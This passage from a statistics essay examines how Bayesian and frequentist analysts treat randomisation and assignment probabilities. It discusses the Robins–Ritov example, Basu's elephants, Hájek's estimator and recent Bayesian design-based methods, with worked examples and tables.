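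The argument is correct for an ideal Bayesian, but she would have a considered opinion about the risk for every combination of 300 factors, and would use people's risk factors to allow for the difference between those in the study and everyone else. A real analyst has no such opinion and writes down a prior that is easy to calculate with. She could not question the epidemiologist about every combination either, but π summarises many of his views in one number, so it is reasonable on Bayesian grounds for her to use it. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022) also maintains that a committed subjective Bayesian can solve the problem.

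What she should do is less clear when the experimenter chose π for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Harmeling and Toussaint, who defended a Bayesian approach in 2007, pointed out that if someone picks θ and π independently, an accidental correlation between them is very unlikely. Ritov and colleagues reply that this is true only if the values for different patients are unrelated. Their example is two independent random walks, in which each step goes up or down by chance. Each walk tends to drift in one direction for a long time, so the correlation between the two is often far from zero, however long they are. Risks and inclusion probabilities could behave the same way if both vary gradually across groups of similar people.

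Ritov and colleagues also prove a result that favours the Bayesian. If some estimator is uniformly accurate, her posterior will be equally accurate for every θ outside a set to which her prior gives zero probability, so under that prior she can be certain that it will be accurate. But when there are many unknowns, a convenient prior can rule out things that nobody meant to rule out. They take a set of unknown quantities that follow a normal distribution with an unknown spread, and calculate the probability that the actual values have distinctly lighter tails than a normal curve. This probability is 82 per cent for 5 quantities, 27 per cent for 50 and 0.25 per cent for 500. With 500 quantities, an analyst who chose the normal curve for convenience has almost ruled out lighter tails, probably without meaning to.

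### Sims and "frequentist pursuit"

The Nobel laureate in Robins and Wasserman's title is the economist Christopher Sims, who had defended the Bayesian side. By their account, he proposed that the Bayesian calculate Z = RY/π(X) for each patient and analyse only those values. She can then choose a model that gives almost the same answer as the weighted average. They also mention a related approach, which Sims did not spell out, in which she keeps the original data and chooses a prior on θ that depends on π.

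Robins and Wasserman agree that both approaches work, but call them "frequentist pursuit", meaning Bayesian analysis adjusted to have good frequentist properties. They see nothing wrong with this, but ask why anyone would bother when the frequentist estimator is available. They also find it odd for a Bayesian to throw away data. From the Bayesian side, Stephens, Nobre and colleagues (2023) similarly say in *Causal Inference Under Mis-Specification* that existing Bayesian methods based on assignment probabilities are not fully Bayesian, and they develop alternatives.

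Ritov and colleagues show what can go wrong with a prior built for one purpose. They suppose that the log odds of recovery are proportional to 1/π, with an unknown multiplier. A Bayesian with this prior gets nearly the same estimate of ψ as the weighted average. On the matching hypothesis, she correctly estimates ψ at 1/2. But the only multiplier that fits is zero, which gives every patient even odds, so she also concludes that half of the patients in each group recover, when the real rates are 3/4 and 1/4. Although her average is right, she would give bad advice to almost any individual patient. A frequentist can use a different estimator for each question, whereas a Bayesian is supposed to answer them all from one posterior.

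This is a fair criticism of that prior, but it doesn't apply to the prior with a separate level for each group, which gets all three numbers right. That one is easy to write down because π has only two values here. When π has thousands of values, the analyst has to decide how recovery varies with π, and she may get this wrong.

Robins and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the Bayesian sees only certain summaries of each patient's traits, including π, and never the traits themselves. She is then like Suppes when he did not know which ball he had drawn from the urn. Since she can't tell one combination of traits from another, the assignment probabilities no longer cancel, and she can use them without breaking any Bayesian rule. But she must agree not to look at data she could have had. The statistician Christian Robert, whom they quote, had objected that the classical Bayesian approach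 does not allow anyone to remove information in this way.

### Basu's elephants

Basu attacked the weighted estimator in a 1971 essay on survey sampling, long before Robins and Ritov used it. In his example, a circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but would rather weigh only one. When he weighed the whole herd three years earlier, an elephant called Sambo was about average, so he plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random choice. They compromise on a draw that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900.

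The draw selects Sambo, who weighs, say, 5 tonnes. The owner is ready to report 250 tonnes, but the statistician divides Sambo's weight by his probability of selection and reports 5.05 tonnes for the whole herd. If the draw had selected Jumbo, a big elephant of perhaps 6 tonnes, the statistician would have reported 29,400 tonnes. In Basu's story the statistician loses his job, although his estimator is unbiased, because the rare enormous estimates balance the usual tiny one.

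Basu's example shows that an unbiased estimator can be useless, but not that every weighted estimator is. The example is consistent with the bound on the variance, because with n = 1 and δ = 1/4,900 the bound 1/(nδ²) is about 24 million, which is too large to rule out a useless estimate. In the 1,600-patient trial, there are hundreds of recoveries and none counts more than four times, so no single one can dominate the estimate.

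The Czech statistician Jaroslav Hájek suggested a simple repair in his comment on the essay. We divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of units. With a single elephant, the sampling weight cancels, and the estimate is 50 times whatever that elephant weighs, as the owner wanted. In the trial, the estimate on the matching hypothesis is still 1/2. The repaired estimator is slightly biased but often more precise. On the constant hypothesis, it reduces the standard deviation from 0.028 to 0.020. The plain recovery rate among the treated has a standard deviation of 0.017, so protecting against the matching hypothesis loses very little precision here.

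The repair still leaves out what the owner knows. If the draw had selected Jumbo, he would have remembered that Jumbo was heavier than average and reduced the estimate. Robins and Wasserman accept a criticism of this kind, writing that the simple weighted average can exceed 1, can be very inefficient and uses nothing about the patients' traits except π. They prefer a version that predicts each patient's outcome from the traits and includes 1/π among the predictors. A Bayesian would recognise most of this, but the two sides still disagree over whether 1/π belongs in the prediction when nobody believes that it affects recovery. The frequentist includes it to protect herself against errors in the rest of her model.

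### Trials and observational studies

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has written that randomised trials should not be "put on a pedestal". Researchers who only observe which patients receive a treatment can also estimate its effect, provided that they have recorded every trait that influences both treatment and recovery. Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*, find that trials have an advantage even when this condition holds. In an observational study, nobody knows the assignment probabilities, π. They argue that if even one of the traits is continuous, such as exact age, no estimator of the average effect is then uniformly consistent without further assumptions. In a trial, the experimenter knows π, so she has a uniformly consistent estimator and confidence intervals that keep their stated error rate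 while narrowing at the usual speed.

Dimmery and Munger (2025), in *Enough?*, call the statistical argument "unimpeachable" but question how much it matters in practice. The proof relies on functions that become more complicated as the sample grows. If the assignment probabilities in real observational studies are fairly simple, a researcher can estimate them well and loses little. Aronow and colleagues say that these functions are often complicated in their experience, and that it is often hard to tell whether a given one is simple. Dimmery and Munger see a contradiction between these two claims and want evidence about real studies instead of intuitions. They add that even a perfect trial concerns one group of people in one place at one time. Another comment, *Why are RCTs the Gold Standard?*, holds that the key difference between trials and observational studies is epistemological, not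 statistical.

Both sides discuss a real example, recommender systems, which choose what people see online. Their assignment probabilities are complicated, but someone could know them exactly because a computer calculates them, and Aronow and colleagues want companies to record and share them. Dimmery, who used to work at Meta, and Munger warn that engineers often add rules that override the program's choice. The recorded probability then differs from the probability that a user actually sees an item, and weighting by it would give a wrong answer.

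Basu accepted randomisation, but this argument bears on the dispute with him because it also gives a reason to use π in the analysis. A Bayesian whose answer would be the same whether or not she knew π gives up the advantage that Aronow and colleagues claim for trials over observational studies.

### When every patient has the same probability

In most of the experiments that Basu and Lindley discussed, the assignment probabilities are simple. Suppose the experimenter treats exactly half of the 1,600 patients, chosen at random, so that π is 1/2 for everyone. Each recovery among the 800 treated patients then counts twice, and dividing the total by 1,600 gives their recovery rate. If she treats a quarter of the patients, each recovery counts four times, and the result is again the recovery rate among the treated. So neither the frequentist's estimate nor the Bayesian's depends on the value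 of π.

When π is 1/2 for everyone, a Bayesian needs no special prior. Robins and Wasserman point out that a prior that treats the patients as exchangeable then leads to an estimate that improves with sample size as fast as the weighted average does, a result they credit to the statistician William Ericson (1969). This is the prior with one common level, which failed on the matching hypothesis but succeeds now because a patient's prospects cannot be related to a probability that never varies. Wasserman accepts that randomising matters to Bayesians for this kind of reason. In a passage that Andrew Gelman quotes in *Progress! (on the understanding of the role of randomization in Bayesian inference)* (2013), Wasserman writes that the posterior is highly sensitive to the prior without randomisation and much less so with it.

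Both analysts still need to know that the probability is the same for everyone, or at least unrelated to the patients' prospects, but they do not need to know its value. Basu's biased coin, which gave the first-listed animal the improved diet only a quarter of the time, falls between the two kinds of trial. A weighted estimate would count a treated animal three times as heavily if it came first. If the order of the list has nothing to do with growth, as the scientist believes, the weights only make his estimate less precise, but they protect him if he is mistaken. With 15 pairs, he can think about how he made the list and judge whether the order is related to growth. With 300 risk factors and a complicated rule, nobody can check whether the probabilities are related to the outcome, so the protection is worth much more.

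Robins and Ritov's result also concerns estimates, not significance levels. The experimenter calculates the weighted average from the patients she has, using each treated patient's assignment probability, and doesn't need to list the allocations she might have drawn. Those allocations matter only for the guarantee about how far the estimate tends to be from the truth over repeated draws. A Bayesian can accept that π is useful in a complicated trial and still deny that 1/32,768 measures the evidence in Basu's diet experiment.

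## Two Bayesian methods built on the randomisation distribution

Two recent methods try to connect a Bayesian analysis with the randomisation distribution, including the results that other possible allocations would have given. The complete data give a flat likelihood, as in Lindley's example, so both methods update on a summary of the data instead, such as the difference between the group means.

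### Leavitt's normal curve

In *Randomization-based, Bayesian inference of causal effects*, Leavitt (2023) puts the prior directly on the average effect, so the researcher does not need a prior on individual potential outcomes. The procedure has four steps.

1. Calculate the difference between the group means and its standard error, using Neyman's conservative variance.
2. Give each possible average effect a prior probability.
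3. For each possible effect, work out how many standard errors separate it from the observed difference. The height of the normal curve at that distance is its likelihood.
4. Multiply each likelihood by the prior, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

In the four-unit trial from the beginning, the difference was 1.75, with a standard error of 1.42. Suppose, for simplicity, that the researcher gives probability 1/3 each to effects of 0, 1.75 and 3.5. Effects of 0 and 3.5 are both 1.24 standard errors from the observed difference, where the curve is 47 per cent as high as at its peak. Their probabilities therefore fall to 24 per cent each, and the probability of 1.75 rises to 52 per cent.

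Leavitt calls the normal curve a "working model" and doesn't assume that it is true. He uses random allocation to prove how the procedure behaves over repeated allocations. His first result is a Bayesian version of unbiasedness: if the prior is flat, the most probable effect, averaged over all possible allocations, equals the true average effect. This follows from Neyman's result, because the most probable effect is then always the observed difference. It would hold with any positive standard error, so it isn't evidence that the posterior has the right width. With a flat prior, the four-unit trial gives an 89 per cent probability that the average effect is positive, although the randomisation test gave a significance level of 1/3.

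The second result is a version of consistency. As the trial grows, the posterior probability that the average effect lies within any small distance of the truth approaches 1, if the prior does not rule out the true effect. Leavitt also requires that neither group shrinks to a negligible share of the trial, that the means and variances of the potential outcomes converge, and that extreme outcomes do not dominate.

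Leavitt's example has 20 units, half of them treated, and a treatment that adds 10 to every outcome. The prior gives probability 1/2 each to effects of 5 and 10. He then copies the population 5, 10 and 50 times, and draws 1,000 allocations at each size. The posterior concentrates more and more on 10 as the population grows. By a rough calculation, the posterior favours 5 whenever the observed difference is below 7.5, which happens in about 29 per cent of allocations with 20 units, 11 per cent with 100, 4 per cent with 200 and almost none with 1,000. This assumes that untreated outcomes have a standard deviation of 10, as in the distribution he drew them from.

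### Drawing the allocation again

Huch and colleagues derive the likelihood from the random allocation of treatments. They assume that the experimenter knows the probability of every allocation, that the allocation did not depend on the potential outcomes, and that each unit's observed outcome is the one it would show whenever it received the same treatment. The analyst also needs a model of the effect, the simplest being that the treatment adds the same amount θ to every unit's outcome.

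Unusually, they hold the observed outcomes fixed but treat the allocation as if it were still to be drawn. In the four-unit trial, the observed outcomes are the untreated scores of units 1 and 4 (1.2 and 3.6) and the treated scores of units 2 and 3 (4.9 and 3.4). For any θ, the analyst can fill in the missing scores and calculate the difference that each of the six draws would produce. The likelihood of θ is the probability that a draw produces the difference she observed.

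If she counts only differences of exactly 1.75, this probability is 1/6 for all but five values of θ, so she learns almost nothing. One remedy is to count differences close to 1.75 as well, as the table does for those within 0.5.

| Treated units | If θ = 0 | If θ = 1.75 | If θ = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 (the actual draw) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 2 and 4 | 1.95 | 3.70 | 5.45 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.45 | 2.20 | 3.95 |
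| 1 and 2 | −0.45 | 1.30 | 3.05 |
| 1 and 4 | −1.75 | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| 1 and 3 | −1.95 | −0.20 | 1.55 |
| Draws within 0.5 of 1.75 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Prior probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Posterior probability | 25% | 50% | 25% |

This is close to the result from Leavitt's curve, but it is fragile. If she counts only differences within 0.25 of 1.75, each column has two such differences, and the posterior is the same as the prior. Another remedy is to replace the scores with their ranks, which gives 17, 50 and 33 per cent. These choices matter less in larger trials. Huch and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior approaches a normal curve as the trial grows. With this model, the curve centres on the average effect even if the effect varies between units, but its width can then be wrong unless the groups are the same size or their outcomes are equally variable.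 Leavitt's conservative standard error avoids that problem.

Huch and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials with five units per group, drawing the true effect from the prior each time. They recorded how often each method's 95 per cent interval contained the true effect.

| Method | Intervals containing the effect | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, conservative standard error | 88.2% | 24.1 |
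| Normal likelihood, similar to Leavitt's | 89.3% | 20.2 |
| New method, normal approximation | 95.9% | 26.8 |
| New method, near misses | 96.7% | 30.4 |
| New method, ranks | 98.0% | 30.7 |

With 1,000 units per group, the first three methods were all close to 95 per cent. (The researchers did not run the last two at that size.)

The new method does better in the small trials, but a fully Bayesian interval would contain the effect exactly 95 per cent of the time when the effects come from the prior. The excess over 95 per cent arises because the method uses the allocation twice, first to determine which scores are known and then to calculate the difference. As the top row of the four-unit table shows, the actual draw reproduces the observed difference whatever θ is, so it supports every effect equally. When Huch and colleagues supplied a difference from a fresh draw of the same units, which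 no real experimenter could do, the intervals contained the effect between 94.9 and 95.5 per cent of the time.

They also reanalysed an experiment in which 1,743 British adults ordered from a virtual fast-food restaurant. People whose menus had 75 per cent lower-calorie options ordered 71 fewer calories on average than people whose menus had 25 per cent. None of 100,000 allocations simulated on the assumption that the menu had no effect gave a difference that large. But orders varied more in one group than in the other, which a constant effect could not explain. A more flexible model gave clear evidence of a reduction only among people who would have ordered about 840 to 1,050 calories from the 25 per cent menu.

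That last finding depends on the flexible model's assumptions as well as the draw. *Untangling Sample and Population Level Estimands in Bayesian Causal Computation* (2025) notes that data of this kind cannot show how a person's two potential outcomes are related, so that relationship comes from the model's assumptions. One of these assumptions is that people who order more from one menu tend to order more from the other.

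### Setting aside who was treated

A strict Bayesian uses everything she knows, including which units received the treatment. Neither method meets that standard, and Huch and colleagues say that neither is fully Bayesian.

Their own method departs further from it. An analyst who records 4.9 as unit 2's treated score knows that unit 2 received the treatment, yet she averages over three draws in which it did not. This has the consequences Lindley complained of. If the experimenter had tossed a coin within the pairs 1–2 and 3–4, the draws "3 and 4" and "1 and 2" would have been impossible. Each column of the table would then have two near misses among four draws, and the posterior would be 1/3 for each effect instead of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. The analyst's beliefs about the effect would change only because two allocations that nobody drew had been ruled out, since the units, the scores, the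 prior and the actual allocation would all be the same.

Huch and colleagues compare their approach with regression, in which a Bayesian usually holds traits such as age fixed instead of modelling them. The comparison justifies holding the observed scores fixed, but not treating the allocation as unknown, because an analyst who holds age fixed still uses everyone's actual age.

Leavitt's method does not use the other allocations in the calculation once the researcher has chosen a formula for the standard error. Someone who learned only the difference and its standard error could reasonably use the same normal curve. Leavitt accepts that a summary may lose information, but defends using one because the guarantees then need no model of the potential outcomes. These guarantees are about repeated draws, however, so Basu would not accept them as a reason to believe the posterior from one trial.

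The better defence is practical. A Bayesian who uses all the data needs a model for all of it, and the Robins–Ritov problem shows that a convenient model can fail badly. An analyst may do better with a rough model of one summary than with an elaborate model that she doesn't believe either. This defence fails when she knows something relevant that the summary omits. For example, if units 2 and 3 were visibly the healthiest, both methods in their basic form would still assign a probability of about a half to an effect of 1.75. Huch and colleagues describe an extension that uses recorded traits, but the analyst has to decide which traits matter, as she would in any Bayesian analysis.

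### When the names make no difference

A Bayesian can sometimes ignore data without losing anything. Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Counting Defiers*, imagine a doctor who randomly chooses three of her six patients and offers to pay them to quit smoking. Two of the three with the offer quit, and so does one of the three without it. There are four types of patient: those who would quit either way, only with the offer, only without it, or not at all. For any mix of types, the doctor can count how many of the 20 possible allocations would give these results. The table shows four mixes and the posterior probability of each if she gave each a prior probability of 1/4.

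| Either way | Only with offer | Only without offer | Not at all | Allocations giving these results | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 23% |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 17% |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 34% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 26% |

The likelihood is no longer flat, because the doctor is comparing numbers of patients of each type, not tables that specify each patient's type. She can also get the same posterior by holding the actual allocation fixed and, for each mix, treating every way of distributing the types among the six patients as equally probable. The share of these arrangements that would give her results is again 8, 6, 12 or 9 out of 20, depending on the mix. Basu could accept this posterior, since it uses all the data and ignores the patients' names only because the doctor sees no relevant difference between the patients. But the probabilities come from her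 opinion of the patients, much as Lane's did, and she would hold the same probabilities however she had chosen the three patients.

Six patients provide little evidence, and her probability that the offer changes nobody's behaviour has risen only from 25 to 26 per cent. Christy and Kowalski stress that the evidence about such mixes is weak. In a later paper, *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population*, Chen, Roth and Spiess (2025) prove that for any even number of units, there are priors under which no trial data would change the probability that a treatment helps some units and harms others.

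Suppose a trial has two patients, one of whom is chosen at random for treatment. A doctor gives probability 1/2 to the case where one patient would survive only if treated and the other only if untreated, 1/4 to both surviving regardless, and 1/4 to both dying regardless. In the first case, both survive if the draw picks the patient who needs the treatment, and otherwise both die, so each result has probability 1/2. The other two cases together also give each result probability 1/2, so the doctor's probability for the first case stays at 1/2 whichever result occurs. Repeated draws with the same two patients would settle whether the first case is true, but as Chen and colleagues point out, a real experimenter sees only one draw.

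### An interval for every prior

In *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, Kline and Masten (2025) aim for an interval that both frequentists and Bayesians can accept. In their example, three treated units score 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, three untreated units score 0.1, 0 and 0.2, and all scores must lie between 0 and 1. The score each unit would have had under the other condition is missing and could be anything in that range, so the average effect could be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.83. If the mean of the missing scores under each condition is within 0.2 of the observed mean under that condition, the range narrows to between 0.47 and 0.82.

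Kline and Masten use the random allocation to set the size of this allowance. For each possible table of potential outcomes, they calculate the probability that a random allocation would leave the groups within a given distance of each other, and they take the lowest of these probabilities. The allowance for a 90 per cent interval is the smallest distance for which that lowest probability is at least 90 per cent. The interval contains the average effect in at least 90 per cent of random allocations, even when the trial is small and effects vary between units. They say that the posterior probability that the interval contains the effect is also at least 90 per cent, for any prior on the potential outcomes.

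The frequentist guarantee is sound, but the Bayesian one needs a qualification. Suppose a reader was certain before the trial that the treatment does nothing and that the six units would score exactly what they did. The data fit her belief, so she is still certain that the effect is zero. If the interval excludes zero, her posterior probability that it contains the effect is 0, whatever its stated percentage. That percentage combines a prior with the chances of the draw, without updating on the allocation that occurred. Kline and Masten contrast this with the fully Bayesian approach and quote Greenland and Robins, who wrote in 2009 that randomisation supplies a prior for the imbalance that "applies after allocation as well as before". That is reasonable for a reader who learns nothing about the imbalance from the allocation. The certain reader is an extreme case, but anyone with a definite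 opinion about which units would score well can learn something about the imbalance by seeing who was treated.
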